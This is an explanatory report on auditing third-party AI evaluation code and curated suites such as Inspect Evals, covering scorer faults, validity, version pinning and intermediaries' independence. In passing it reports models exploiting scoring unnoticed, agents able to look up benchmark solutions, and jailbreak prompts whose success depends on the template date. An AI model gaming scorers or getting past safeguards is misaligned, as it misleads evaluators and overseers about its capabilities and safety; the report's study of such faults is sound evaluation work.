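# Auditing third-party AI evaluation code and curated evaluation suites

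## What is third-party evaluation code, and what does it mean to audit it?

An evaluation, or eval, of an AI model is a set of tasks and the code that presents them to the model and scores what it does. Laboratories, government institutes and academic researchers run evaluations to find out how well a model writes software, answers medical questions or breaks into computers. Often they don't write the evaluation themselves, but download it from its authors or from a collection that someone else maintains. The downloaded program is third-party evaluation code. An evaluation suite is a collection of evaluations that someone selects, maintains and distributes together.

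*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance for outside testers who use evaluations that others built. It comes from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement, and advises testers to document what each candidate benchmark (a common name for an evaluation) claims to measure, check how accurate the claim is, and look at the test items by hand where they can. An audit is an examination of an evaluation's code, data or records by someone who did not write it, so these steps already amount to a modest one. But the term covers several quite different inquiries, which are hard to tell apart without knowing what an evaluation consists of.

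### One task from start to finish

Inspect is a framework, meaning general software that runs evaluations written for it, developed by the UK AI Security Institute and a company called Meridian Labs. Its documentation includes an example evaluation, a capture-the-flag challenge in which a model searches a computer system for a hidden string of characters, the flag. The evaluation takes about twenty lines of Python, because the components those lines call do nearly all the work.

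The evaluation starts with a dataset item, which consists of an input (the text of the challenge) and a target (the flag that counts as correct). If the target is wrong, good code later in the evaluation can't correct it. The prompt template is next, and it is the fixed wording that accompanies every item. In the specimen, it tells the model that it is a Capture the Flag player and should find the flag. The wording is in the source file, but it is text, not program logic. Only the tested model interprets it, so nobody can work out its effect by reading it.

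The agent program and its tools are written code. The program asks the model for a next step, carries it out, returns the result, and repeats this until the model submits an answer, with up to three attempts. One of the tools runs whatever shell commands the model composes. The tested model is a learned component, so its behaviour comes from trained weights rather than written rules. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the agent program together.

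All this happens in an environment, in this case a Docker container, which isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the machine. An auditor can read the configuration file that describes the container, but building the container usually pulls in software written by many other people. The hardware can also affect scores. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), infrastructure settings can shift coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes by more than the gap between the top models.

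Then the scorer turns the model's output into a score. The scorer in the flag challenge checks whether the flag occurs anywhere in the submitted answer. This is ordinary code, so a reader can predict its result for any answer. For example, an answer that lists ten guesses passes if one of them is the flag. Inspect's other example uses SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with free-text answers. Its scorer gives the response and the correct answer to a language model, called a model judge. The UK AI Security Institute's default instructions call for a line reading "GRADE: C" or "GRADE: I", and a search pattern extracts the letter. A reader can inspect the instructions and the pattern, but the grade comes from a learned model, and reading the code does not reveal that model's errors. In Inspect's tutorial, the tested model grades its own answers unless the user names a different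 judge.

The aggregate score is also computed by code, usually as an average, and even an average requires decisions about which items to count. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one crash during scoring, and one verdict from a model judge that the program could not parse. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the crash had instead happened while the agent was still working, and the user had turned on the option to score partial work, an incorrect verdict on that item would lower the accuracy to 1/3.

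The last part is the log, which is data from a single run. It holds the transcript (the sequence of messages, tool calls and results) and the run's settings. The parts before it determine what may happen when someone runs the evaluation.

### The parties

Several parties contribute to one published score. OpenAI wrote SimpleQA, although Inspect's example takes its questions from a version that an account named "codelion" hosts on Hugging Face, a public repository for models and datasets. The UK institute and Meridian Labs wrote the framework, Inspect. An intermediary organisation may also collect, check or distribute evaluations it did not necessarily write; one such organisation produces Inspect Evals, a package of ready-made evaluations for Inspect. Someone then runs the evaluation on a model supplied by its developer or by a company that hosts it. NAAIMES warns that different providers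 may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. The reader of the score usually sees a percentage and a name.

One organisation can fill several of these roles, as when a laboratory tests its own model on its own benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* lists what the person running the evaluation can change without editing the source: the agent program, the environment, the number of items, the number of attempts at each item and, if the author followed the framework's convention, the model judge. Only the dataset, the scorer and the metrics stay fixed. So two people with identical copies of carefully reviewed code can honestly report different scores.

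### A scorer that rejects "4.00"

In this constructed example, the question is "A deposit of 200 dollars earns 2% interest in a year. How much interest is that, in dollars?" and the answer key is "4". Ten models give one answer each. A strict scorer compares each answer with the key character by character. A tolerant scorer deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas, converts the rest into a number, and compares the numbers. A careful human reader also marks the ten answers.

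| Answer | Strict scorer | Tolerant scorer | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| `4` | right | right | right |
| `4` | right | right | right |
| `4.00` | wrong | right | right |
| `4.0` | wrong | right | right |
| `$4` | wrong | right | right |
| `$4.00` | wrong | right | right |
| `four dollars` | wrong | wrong | right |
| `4%` | wrong | right | wrong |
| `204` | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| `2` | wrong | wrong | wrong |
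| Score | 20% | 70% | 70% |

The strict scorer rejects five good answers out of seven. The tolerant scorer wrongly rejects "four dollars" and wrongly accepts "4%", which is not an amount of money. These two mistakes cancel, so its total matches the human reader's, and they show up only when the two sets of scores are compared answer by answer.

Real scorers differ in which variations in answer formatting they tolerate. The scorer for GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, is public on Hugging Face and deletes percent signs, as the constructed scorer does. Inspect's numeric matching removes currency symbols and thousands separators but keeps the percent sign, which the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer* describes as ambiguous.

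Faults of this kind are common. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, examined model answers from HELM, a public leaderboard. On one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic questions, the grader had accepted `$7` and rejected `$7.00`. When they checked the first 100 GSM8K questions by hand, about 30 were invalid. About 93% of those had grading faults, and the rest had ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys. Finding such faults takes a lot of work, because the reviewer has to look at the models' answers as well as the question and the key.

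They can also be large. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, in part because the grader penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the grading and to some ambiguous or unrepeatable tasks, and with a less restrictive agent program. Those changes were made together, so we can't tell from these scores how much the strict grader alone lowered the result.

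Strict matching can distort comparisons because it may lower some scores more than others. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared answers given with and without a misleading hint. Its strict parser counted 154 of 400 responses correct without the hint and 0 of 400 with it, which looked like a strong effect of the hint. But every rejected response contained the correct answer followed by a source marker, and the marker happened to appear more often with the hint. With the marker deleted, all 800 responses were correct.

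Strict scoring can still be reasonable when the prompt demands a bare number, because a model that writes a sentence has failed to follow an instruction. In the search-agent study, however, the prompt had asked for the marker that the parser could not handle. An auditor therefore has to read the prompt and the scorer together. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, had a similar problem when exact matching treated "2-6" written with a hyphen and the same range written with a dash as different answers. It kept exact matching and turned some items into forced-choice questions, which avoids mismatches in wording but may make the items easier.

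### Four questions inside one word

The practice of checking evaluations is young. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards institute, describes consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge". It is perhaps not surprising, then, that people use "audit" for at least four different inquiries:

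- Is the code safe to run?
- Does it do what its description says?
- Does it measure what it claims to measure?
- Did it produce the published score?

Safety depends on what the program does to the machine and the network around it. An auditor can assess this by reading the source code, checking the outside packages it installs, and observing a run in an isolated environment. Safety is separate from the quality of the score, so the strict scorer in the example above still counts as safe.

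To check whether code matches its description, an auditor needs the description, the code, and some inputs whose correct verdict is already known. The most useful of these inputs is a reference solution, an answer or program that the authors supply as correct, because a scorer that rejects it is plainly faulty. Anthropic mentions a mismatch that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, discovered in its own tasks. The instructions asked agents to reach a stated threshold, but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions were penalised. Whether a scorer is faulty also depends on how its description is worded. The strict scorer for the interest question is correct if its documentation specifies "exact match", but the same code has a bug if the documentation specifies that it grades arithmetic.

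An evaluation is valid if it measures what it claims to measure, and most of the evidence for validity lies outside the code. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) splits validity into two conditions. Task validity means that a model succeeds at the task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity means that the evaluation returns a positive result if and only if the model succeeded at the task. The strict scorer violates outcome validity, even where its documentation promises exact matching. To assess task validity, an auditor needs a precise definition of the capability, a rationale for the choice of tasks, people who know the subject to read the items, and preferably human results for comparison.

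A program can run as intended and still give better scores to models that misunderstand a prompt, which a code review would miss. Truong and colleagues give an example from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. To test whether models produce negative stereotypes, one prompt asks in heavy slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who is a technology entrepreneur. Models that didn't realize "bird" meant a woman, and wrote about an actual bird, scored better.

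Answering the last question, about the published score, requires records. *ReproBridge* (2026), which studies how to make machine-learning research reproducible, requires each reference score to come with the starting version of the code, the scripts and edits, the environment and hardware, the configuration and random seeds, the raw outputs, and the procedure that extracted the score from them. It never counts a score file that arrives with the code as a measurement. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of published papers, similarly requires the number to come from outputs that the run itself produced. For everyday testing, NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs together with the model version, the provider, the settings and the commit hash, which identifies one exact state of a code repository.

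Complete records can prove that the strict scorer produced its 20%, but 20% is still a poor measure of the ten models' knowledge. A sound evaluation also doesn't guarantee that a score reported under its name is sound, since the person who reported it may have used a different agent program or half of the items. The four questions are independent, with one partial exception. A program that departs badly from its description will seldom measure what it was meant to measure, but matching the description does little to establish that the evaluation is valid.

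An audit's answers also go out of date, because they apply only to the version audited. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) calls for a new audit of its proposed safeguards whenever the task environment, the checking program, the software that runs the tasks or the scoring rule changes.

### Open code, open data, open results

How much an outsider can check depends on what the parties publish. An evaluation has open code if anyone can read and run the program that presents and scores the tasks. It has open data if anyone can see the test items and their answer keys. It has open results if anyone can see the score for each item in a particular run, and ideally the transcripts, rather than only an overall percentage.

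Any of these can exist without the others. An author can publish the program and keep the questions private, so that developers cannot train on them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) defends a similar arrangement, arguing that transparency should apply mainly to procedures, credentials and validity testing, and not necessarily to live test items. Official programmes also withhold data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes one that tests models on data they have not seen in advance. The public gets only the data when a benchmark's questions and answer keys are free to download but a laboratory tests its model with an unpublished prompt and scorer and announces a single figure.

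Open results are useful even without the question wording or the scorer's code. The statistical method of Truong and colleagues uses only a grid showing which models got which items right, and it flags an item as suspect if models that do well overall tend to fail it. Human experts still need the wording to confirm that the item is faulty. In the nine benchmarks that the team examined, experts confirmed up to 84% of the flagged items.

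A published repository is not enough to identify which code ran. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot audit, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclose about how their evaluations were run. Papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for papers on older, classical benchmarks. None of the agent benchmark papers fully specified the software that ran the tasks, mainly because they cited repository labels, which can later point to different contents, instead of a fixed fingerprint that identifies the exact environment.

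## Who collects and distributes evaluation code, and what do they check?

A laboratory that wants to run fifty benchmarks could download fifty research repositories, but each would have its own installation steps and way of recording results, and many would be unmaintained. Intermediaries save users this work by collecting evaluations and distributing them in a common form. Some also check what they distribute, though how much they check varies widely. Inspect Evals, the collection built for the Inspect framework, is a useful case to examine in detail because it publishes its procedures and because it switched from strict admission to nearly open listing in 2026.

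### How Inspect Evals began and who pays for it

The UK AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact (a London organisation) and the Vector Institute (a Canadian research institute) founded Inspect Evals. It probably launched publicly in November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute dates *Announcing Inspect Evals* to 13 November, and Arcadia Impact also puts the official launch in that month. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives May 2024 instead. But Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, presented the collection as new and gave May as the month in which the UK AI Security Institute released the Inspect framework. The May date may belong to the framework, or to a few example evaluations that existed before the announcement.

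The collection started with dozens of evaluations. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive counted more than 70 in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). Arcadia Impact counted more than 90 in September 2025, and the collection had passed 120 by May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* gives a figure above 200, probably because it counts tasks, and one evaluation can contain several.

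The UK government has provided most of the money. Arcadia Impact began managing the project under contract to the institute in January 2025, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, paid for volunteer coordination. The sums are small for something that several governments rely on. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact asked the institute to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff. It received £53,000, which paid for the equivalent of 1.2 for three months. It then appealed for another $50,000 on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, and warned that most code reviews and bug fixes would nearly stop without it. Individual grant-makers on the site supplied the money. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 and commented that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or millions.

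The same appeal listed the UK institute, its US counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND as users. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the copy in Inspect Evals, so a mistake in that copy could have reached both the UK and US governments.

It isn't easy to tell who is responsible for Inspect Evals. Jay, its head of technology and standards, once explained on a public forum that Inspect and Inspect Evals have different teams, and conceded that the structure "is pretty confusing". The maintainer has since changed. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the package page for a September release, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection. The same page still lists the institute as the package's author, and the code remains in a UK government account on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Someone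 who finds a fault should report it to Generality Labs, but might contact the institute because it is the listed author.

### What an evaluation had to pass before May 2026

Under the old procedure, the maintainers first decided whether they wanted an evaluation, based on preferences listed in Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*. They looked for evaluations that researchers already used and cited, that leading models had not yet mastered, and that had published results for at least one leading model. They preferred agent tasks to plain questions and answers. They gave priority to work from major laboratories, credible academic groups and well-known safety organisations, and generally turned down evaluations that one person had designed and nobody else had adopted.

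Reputation is an easy way to filter benchmarks, but it is weak evidence that the scoring works. GSM8K is very well established, but Truong and colleagues found that about 30 of its first 100 questions were invalid as HELM presented and graded them.

Someone then had to rewrite the evaluation for Inspect. Arcadia Impact organised much of this work in five-week cohorts, in which one project manager oversaw five to ten volunteer engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan of the evaluation's scope, method and scoring, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed before coding began. Users therefore often download a version written by someone who did not design the benchmark, and that version can have faults that the original did not.

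Contributors had to supply unit tests, which check one component at a time, for any tools and scorers they had written. These tests use fixed text in place of a real model's output, so they take little compute and give the same result every time. But they cover only the answers the contributor thought of. For example, the strict scorer from the interest question would pass a test that feeds it "4" and "5". To catch other problems, contributors also ran the whole evaluation on a few items, and reviewers read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a human could complete the tasks. A broken tool can give a capable model a low score, and readers can't tell from a table of scores whether the tool was broken or the task was hard.

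The comparison with published results was probably the most demanding check. Contributors ran a leading model on the new version, compared its score with the one in the original paper, and had to investigate any difference of more than 5%. Abbas and colleagues report that such differences were fairly common because the original papers often left out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

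This check detects less when fewer items are tested, and contributors often spent no more than $100 or tested only 10–20% of the data. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the model's true score is about 50%, and the contributor tests 100 questions. The standard error is then roughly five percentage points, so a perfect translation would score outside the band about three times in ten. A faulty translation that changes the score by two or three points would usually pass. The check also can't detect a fault in the original, because a faithful copy of a bad scorer should reproduce the published number.

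In its most developed form, the procedure also required three documents, which Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* describes. The first summarised the quality of the code. The second was a validity report on whether the evaluation's name was accurate, its data sound and its scoring appropriate. The third analysed transcripts from each model the contributor had run. For large evaluations, the contributor could use a random sample of 100 transcripts, which has a 63% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of runs.

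Contributors could write these documents themselves, but the project recommended generating them with its workflows for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and spot-checking the result. A human maintainer then read the code, asked for changes and merged the evaluation into the package.

Users had complaints despite this serious procedure. In September 2025, when the last of these requirements may not yet have been in force, Arcadia Impact collected feedback from six staff of the UK institute and two from CAISI. It reported that users did not trust some of the implementations and repeated the quality checks themselves. They had encountered evaluations that crashed, tools with bad settings, and models that had exploited the scoring unnoticed. The last two problems are worse than a crash because the run still finishes and produces a plausible number.

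The procedure also left little evidence about older results. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, took one frozen version of the repository and tried to reconstruct a past claim for each of its 124 eligible evaluations. They succeeded in 14 cases. In the other 110, something was missing, most often a record tying the evidence to the claim, the results needed to compare models, or the decisions of a model judge. A failed reconstruction doesn't mean the evaluation is faulty. Many of the 110 can still be run, but a new run can't show how an old score came about.

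### Why the project stopped taking code

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. It became a register, a list that points to evaluations in their authors' own repositories. The older evaluations stayed in the package.

*About the Register* explains the change by two conflicts, the first between stable results and easy installation. All the evaluations in one package share one set of supporting software, so the maintainers cannot satisfy both an evaluation that needs an old version of a library and one that needs a new version. If they leave the version open, a library update can alter an evaluation even though its own code hasn't changed. Arcadia Impact had already seen version 4.0.0 of a Hugging Face library stop some evaluations entirely. One evaluation in the current package, sciknoweval, does not run on recent versions of Python because a library it depends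 on does not install there. With a register, each evaluation has its own installation, so a change to one can't break another.

The second conflict is between quality and access. Users want reliable evaluations, and the maintainers knew of no way to guarantee reliability without thorough checks. But checking every submission thoroughly discouraged contributors and took more time as the collection grew. The shortage of money probably made this harder, although the maintainers do not give it as a reason.

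Other software projects had made the same move. The maintainers' most detailed example is Helm (unrelated to Stanford's HELM), a tool for installing server software. Helm also started with one shared repository, outgrew it, and moved to a public index of packages that their authors host.

### What the register checks

To list an evaluation, an author submits a short file with a title, a description and a pointer to the code. The code must be installable as a Python project, use Inspect, and define its tasks in Inspect's standard way. The file must name an exact commit, so that users get the version the author submitted. A program then checks the file, and Claude, Anthropic's language model, reviews the code. The guide to the register on Inspect Evals describes ten checks.

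| Check | What it confirms | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| *Automatic* | | |
| Size | The submission adds no more than ten evaluations | Blocks, no override |
| Format | The required fields are present and valid | Blocks, no override |
| Access | The code is in a public GitHub repository | Blocks, no override |
| Commit | The exact version named exists there | Blocks, no override |
| Duplicate | No listed evaluation or task has the same name | Blocks, no override |
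| *Review by Claude* | | |
| Task | The code contains each task where the file places it | Blocks, maintainer can override |
| Runnability | Each task file uses Inspect and builds a task with a dataset and a scorer | Blocks, maintainer can override |
| Description | The title and description match what the code does | Blocks, maintainer can override |
| Security | No cryptocurrency mining, theft of credentials, arbitrary shell commands, or model-written code run without isolation | Blocks, maintainer can override |
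| Similar names | No existing evaluation has a similar name or title | Warns only |

An author whose submission fails can fix the problem and resubmit or, if they think the block is a mistake, post an appeal, which alerts the human maintainers. Before the listing goes live, a reviewer asks the people named as the evaluation's maintainers to acknowledge it, which makes it harder to list someone's work without their knowledge.

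Of the four questions, the checks partly cover safety and description, but not validity or published scores. The "runnability" check only looks for the right components in the code, so an evaluation could pass it and still crash on the first item. An author can also pass the description check by changing the description, since any text that promises exact matching would match the strict scorer. A later section discusses how reliably a language model carries out such a review.

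None of the checks in the table tests validity or compares results with a published score. The project still recommends its former standards on scope, validity and scoring, but an evaluation can be listed without meeting them. The maintainers plan to show how well each evaluation meets those standards, perhaps as a checklist or a combined score, and are considering a minimum standard for admission. For now, a listing mainly means that the code exists, that it has the right structure and that a language model did not flag it as dangerous.

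The register has a few gaps. The Claude review runs for new entries, new versions, and changes to titles, descriptions or tasks, but not for edits that only change the reported results. Those results can also come from an earlier version than the one in the page's download instructions, although the entry records which version produced them. *About the Register* requires the versions of outside files such as datasets to be fixed, but none of the ten checks tests for this, so the questions an evaluation downloads can change even if its code stays the same.

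By late September 2026 the project had restricted access further, accepting proposed code changes only from contributors it had approved in advance. The restriction was still in place on 23 November, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else who finds a fault must report it and upload logs that demonstrate it. Authors can still request new listings through an issue form.

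Requiring logs is useful because a log shows whether a suspected fault affects any results. But it makes more work for the person reporting. A reader who notices a wrong comparison in a scorer now has to run a model, and perhaps pay for it, to make the case in the form the maintainers want, instead of just sending the corrected line.

### Other ways to distribute evaluations

Inspect Evals has tried two arrangements, and other intermediaries use different ones. The table compares who decides which evaluations to include, who maintains them, and who can remove them.

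| Intermediary | Who admits an evaluation | Who maintains it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals register | Its maintainers, after the checks above | The evaluation's authors | The maintainers can delete the listing, the authors can delete the code |
| EleutherAI's evaluation harness | Its maintainers, who review proposed code | The maintainers, with volunteers | The maintainers |
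| Stanford's HELM | The Stanford team | The Stanford team | The Stanford team |
| Harbor registry | Harbor's team, for adapted benchmarks | Whoever wrote the adaptation | Harbor's team |
| MLCommons AILuminate | MLCommons | MLCommons | MLCommons |
| Hugging Face | The person who uploads it | The person who uploads it | That person, or Hugging Face under its content rules |

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, keeps its evaluations in one shared repository, as Inspect Evals used to. Anyone can propose a new one. Contributors are given a checklist, which covers whether the original authors published a reference implementation and, if so, whether the contributor has compared their own version with it. HELM is more centralised, since the Stanford team chooses the evaluations, maintains the code and runs the models. Truong and colleagues could examine HELM's grading only because it publishes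 individual prompts and answers.

An intermediary's version of a test can change a model's score substantially. In 2023, Hugging Face used EleutherAI's harness for a public leaderboard, and the model LLaMA 65B scored far below its published result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face compared three implementations of the test. On the same questions, the model scored about 64% with the original MMLU code and with HELM, but about 49% with the harness. The original code compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four answer letters, whereas the harness compared the probabilities of the full answers. All three implementations were defensible and were called MMLU, so somebody had to run them side by side to find the problem. EleutherAI later revised its version to follow the original.

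Harbor, a framework for agent tasks from the team behind the benchmark Terminal-Bench, makes this comparison part of adapting a benchmark. In what Harbor calls a parity experiment, a contributor runs the same agent and model on the original benchmark and the Harbor version and reports both scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, a catalogue of evaluations that run on Inspect, includes one such result for RExBench, which tests whether agents can extend published AI research. The agent succeeded in 100% of runs in both versions of one of the two tasks, but on the other it succeeded in 100% of runs in Harbor and 66.67% in the original.

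Each version was run only three times, so the large discrepancy comes from one failed run. An agent that succeeds two times in three would succeed in all three runs about 30% of the time, so the result is compatible with a perfect adaptation and also with a considerably easier one. More runs would show which is true, but these tasks need an expensive graphics processor and can take hours, and the contributors already relied on donated model credits. To their credit, they published the number of runs along with the percentages, and one of RExBench's original authors wrote the adaptation.

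The same catalogue lists Harbor's entries next to those of Inspect Evals. Some benchmarks appear in both collections, and SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, appears twice within Harbor. One version hides the project's later history and blocks access to GitHub so that agents can't look up the solution, but the other's description mentions no such protection. Scores from the two may not be comparable, and readers can't tell which version was used if a report gives only the name "SWE-bench Pro".

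MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps much tighter control of AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. The first full version had 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half hidden for official tests. MLCommons runs the official test and grades the answers with a set of language models, so users can't quietly alter the agent program or drop half of the items, as they can with downloaded code. But outsiders can't examine the hidden prompts or repeat the official test, and must trust MLCommons that both are sound.

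Hugging Face, by contrast, lets anyone with an account upload a dataset or a scoring program, and nobody reviews its quality first. The uploader doesn't have to be the author. Inspect's own example, for instance, uses a copy of SimpleQA from the account "codelion". The uploader can also edit or delete the files. Other collections download their questions from Hugging Face, so an evaluation that passed a strict review elsewhere may still depend on an account that no one has reviewed.

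### Strict admission or open listing

The main argument for strict admission is that it avoids repeated work. Suppose twenty teams use an evaluation that takes two days to check properly. If every team does its own check, they spend forty days in total, whereas the intermediary could do it once in two. In practice, many teams won't bother. The feedback to Arcadia Impact described this duplication. Central checking also helps the users least able to check for themselves, such as a small government team with a deadline before a model's release.

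There are also good arguments for open listing. New evaluations appear faster than a team with one or two full-time staff can examine them, and nobody can use an evaluation while it waits in a queue. The old criteria also favoured well-known institutions, so a good evaluation by an unknown researcher was likely to be left out. Under a register, authors keep control of their own code, which they understand better than a volunteer who had five weeks to translate it, and users get the original.

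Abbas and colleagues, who were maintaining Inspect Evals at the time, acknowledge that a central repository could become a single point of failure and spread its errors across the field. Such errors are also harder to notice when every team runs the same code, because their scores agree. When teams write their own versions of a benchmark, differences between their scores may reveal a fault, as happened with MMLU.

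The weakness of open listing is that users may mistake a listing for an endorsement. Users must judge quality themselves from information in the register, most of which has yet to be added and which will help only those who read it. An evaluation's author may also move on to another project, leaving no one to repair the code, whereas central maintainers had a duty to try.

A register seems a sensible answer to a shortage of reviewers, provided that users treat it as an index. An index is enough for someone comparing models out of curiosity, but a government that will use the score to judge whether a model is dangerous needs either an intermediary that has checked the evaluation's results or an audit of its own. An open register could also combine the two policies by marking the few dozen evaluations on which important decisions depend and giving those the full procedure. The maintainers'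 idea of displaying quality information for each entry could develop into this, but they have not committed to it.

### How independent are the intermediaries?

An intermediary decides which tests are easy to run and in what form, so it matters who can put pressure on it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independent evaluation as evaluation in which evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence. This influence can come from the tested model's developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, funding and access to models. They add that evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and continue their work over time.

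The researchers distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over its infrastructure. Their main example is a 2025 joint test of AI agents, for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran a model. The researchers also examined twelve African evaluation projects, and those that controlled their design but not their infrastructure had at most partial independence. The sample is small, and the researchers classified the projects themselves from documents. Still, the distinction is useful for intermediaries, because they usually control their procedures and borrow nearly everything else.

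Inspect Evals is a fairly good case by this standard. Its main known funder, the UK institute, does not sell AI models. But the institute could halve the project's capacity with one contract decision, and it is proud of the priority access that developers give it to leading models. The project also has ties to Anthropic. Claude reviews submissions to the register, the recommended workflows run on Claude Code, and in September 2025 one of the project's engineers was also working as a contractor for Anthropic. There is no sign that any of this has favoured Anthropic's models, and human maintainers can overrule Claude. Even so, adding a second reviewing model from another company would be a simple precaution.

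Ownership of the hosting sites has become a larger concern. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for 12.93 billion dollars (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). Nvidia develops language models and sells the chips on which most leading models run. It will therefore own the main public store of the data that people use to test its products and those of its customers.

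Nvidia is unlikely to secretly change an answer key, because many people have copies of the popular datasets and version records would expose the change. The more realistic risks concern terms and access. A new owner can change prices, limit download speeds, or decide which content breaks the rules. Some authors also keep answer keys in private Hugging Face repositories so that developers can't train on them, and a host can technically read the private files it stores. Nvidia's promise to keep the site open addresses the risk of new terms better than the risk to private files.

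The situation is not entirely new. The Inspect Evals register accepts only public repositories on GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018. Microsoft also develops AI models and owns a large stake in OpenAI, but people have still published evaluations on GitHub that OpenAI's models do badly on. An intermediary could keep its own copy of everything it lists to protect its users against a change of policy or an author deleting a repository. The Inspect Evals register stores only a pointer to each new evaluation, so it can't restore code that is later deleted.

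## How do version control and provenance records make a score traceable?

The Inspect Evals register points to each evaluation with a commit hash. Git, the version control program behind GitHub, saves successive states of a set of files, called commits, and computes a 40-character fingerprint, or hash, for each one. Changing even a comma in a scorer gives the next commit a different hash, so two people who download the commit with the same hash have identical files. Branch names such as "main" don't guarantee this because they move to each new commit. An author can also move a tag, a readable label such as "v1.2", so Inspect Evals' *Prepare Eval For Submission* asks for the full hash and rules out branches and tags.

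Programmers call this pinning, which means fixing something to one exact version. But the hash pins only the files in the repository, and an evaluation usually needs much more.

### What a commit hash leaves open

Many evaluations download their questions when they run. By default, Inspect downloads a dataset from Hugging Face once and then reuses the copy saved on the machine. A team that first ran an evaluation in January may still be using January's questions in June, while a second team with the same code downloads a corrected set. An author can prevent this mismatch by naming an exact dataset revision in the code.

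A publisher can also attach a container image tag such as `python:3.12` to a new image at any time, whereas a digest, a fingerprint of the image's contents, always identifies the same one. Software libraries can change too, unless the repository has a lockfile that lists the exact version of each. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve the software around an agent, is a good example of thorough pinning. It fixes the versions of its datasets and libraries, keeps a file in the repository that assigns each item to a split of the data, and saves every program the models produce as a commit.

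Outsiders can't pin the version of a model that a company hosts. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, pinned the weights and serving software of open models. For GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, it recorded the model's name and the time of the run, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Readers can use the time to work out which results a change could have affected, but they can't use it to rerun the old model.

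The prompt can change even when the code stays the same. Many open models come with a template that inserts a date, usually today's, into the hidden text before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six open models on 96 items from each of four benchmarks, changing only the date, which they set to nine different days between 2024 and 2026. Between two dates, a median of 6.6% of the items switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%.

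Most of these switches cancelled out, so the overall score typically moved by only about two percentage points. The date therefore matters less for a leaderboard than for an auditor who examines individual items. Zahran and colleagues reran 786 prompts that broke through one model's safeguards on a particular date, and only 68–85% of them still worked on eight other plausible dates. An auditor who failed to reproduce one of these results could wrongly conclude that the original report was mistaken and miss a real fault.

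The models were small, with at most 24 billion parameters, so the numbers may differ for leading models. Fixing the date is an easy remedy, and reruns that did so gave identical output. But none of the eleven evaluation packages and leaderboards the researchers checked, including HELM and EleutherAI's harness, fixes the date by default.

### When are two versions of a test comparable?

A hash shows that two copies of an evaluation differ, but not whether the difference matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions for users changes the hash, just as a new scorer does. Inspect Evals therefore also gives each task a version, such as 3-A, following the rules in its *Task Versioning* document.

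In a task version such as 3-A, the number rises when a change could make the same model score differently, such as a new prompt, a changed dataset, a different scoring rule, or a bug fix that affects results. The letter advances when a change affects how users call the task. If the author renames the setting `max_toks` to `max_tokens`, old commands stop working but the scores stay comparable, so 3-A becomes 3-B. One change can advance both parts. Neither part ever goes back, so 1-C can become 2-C but not 2-A.

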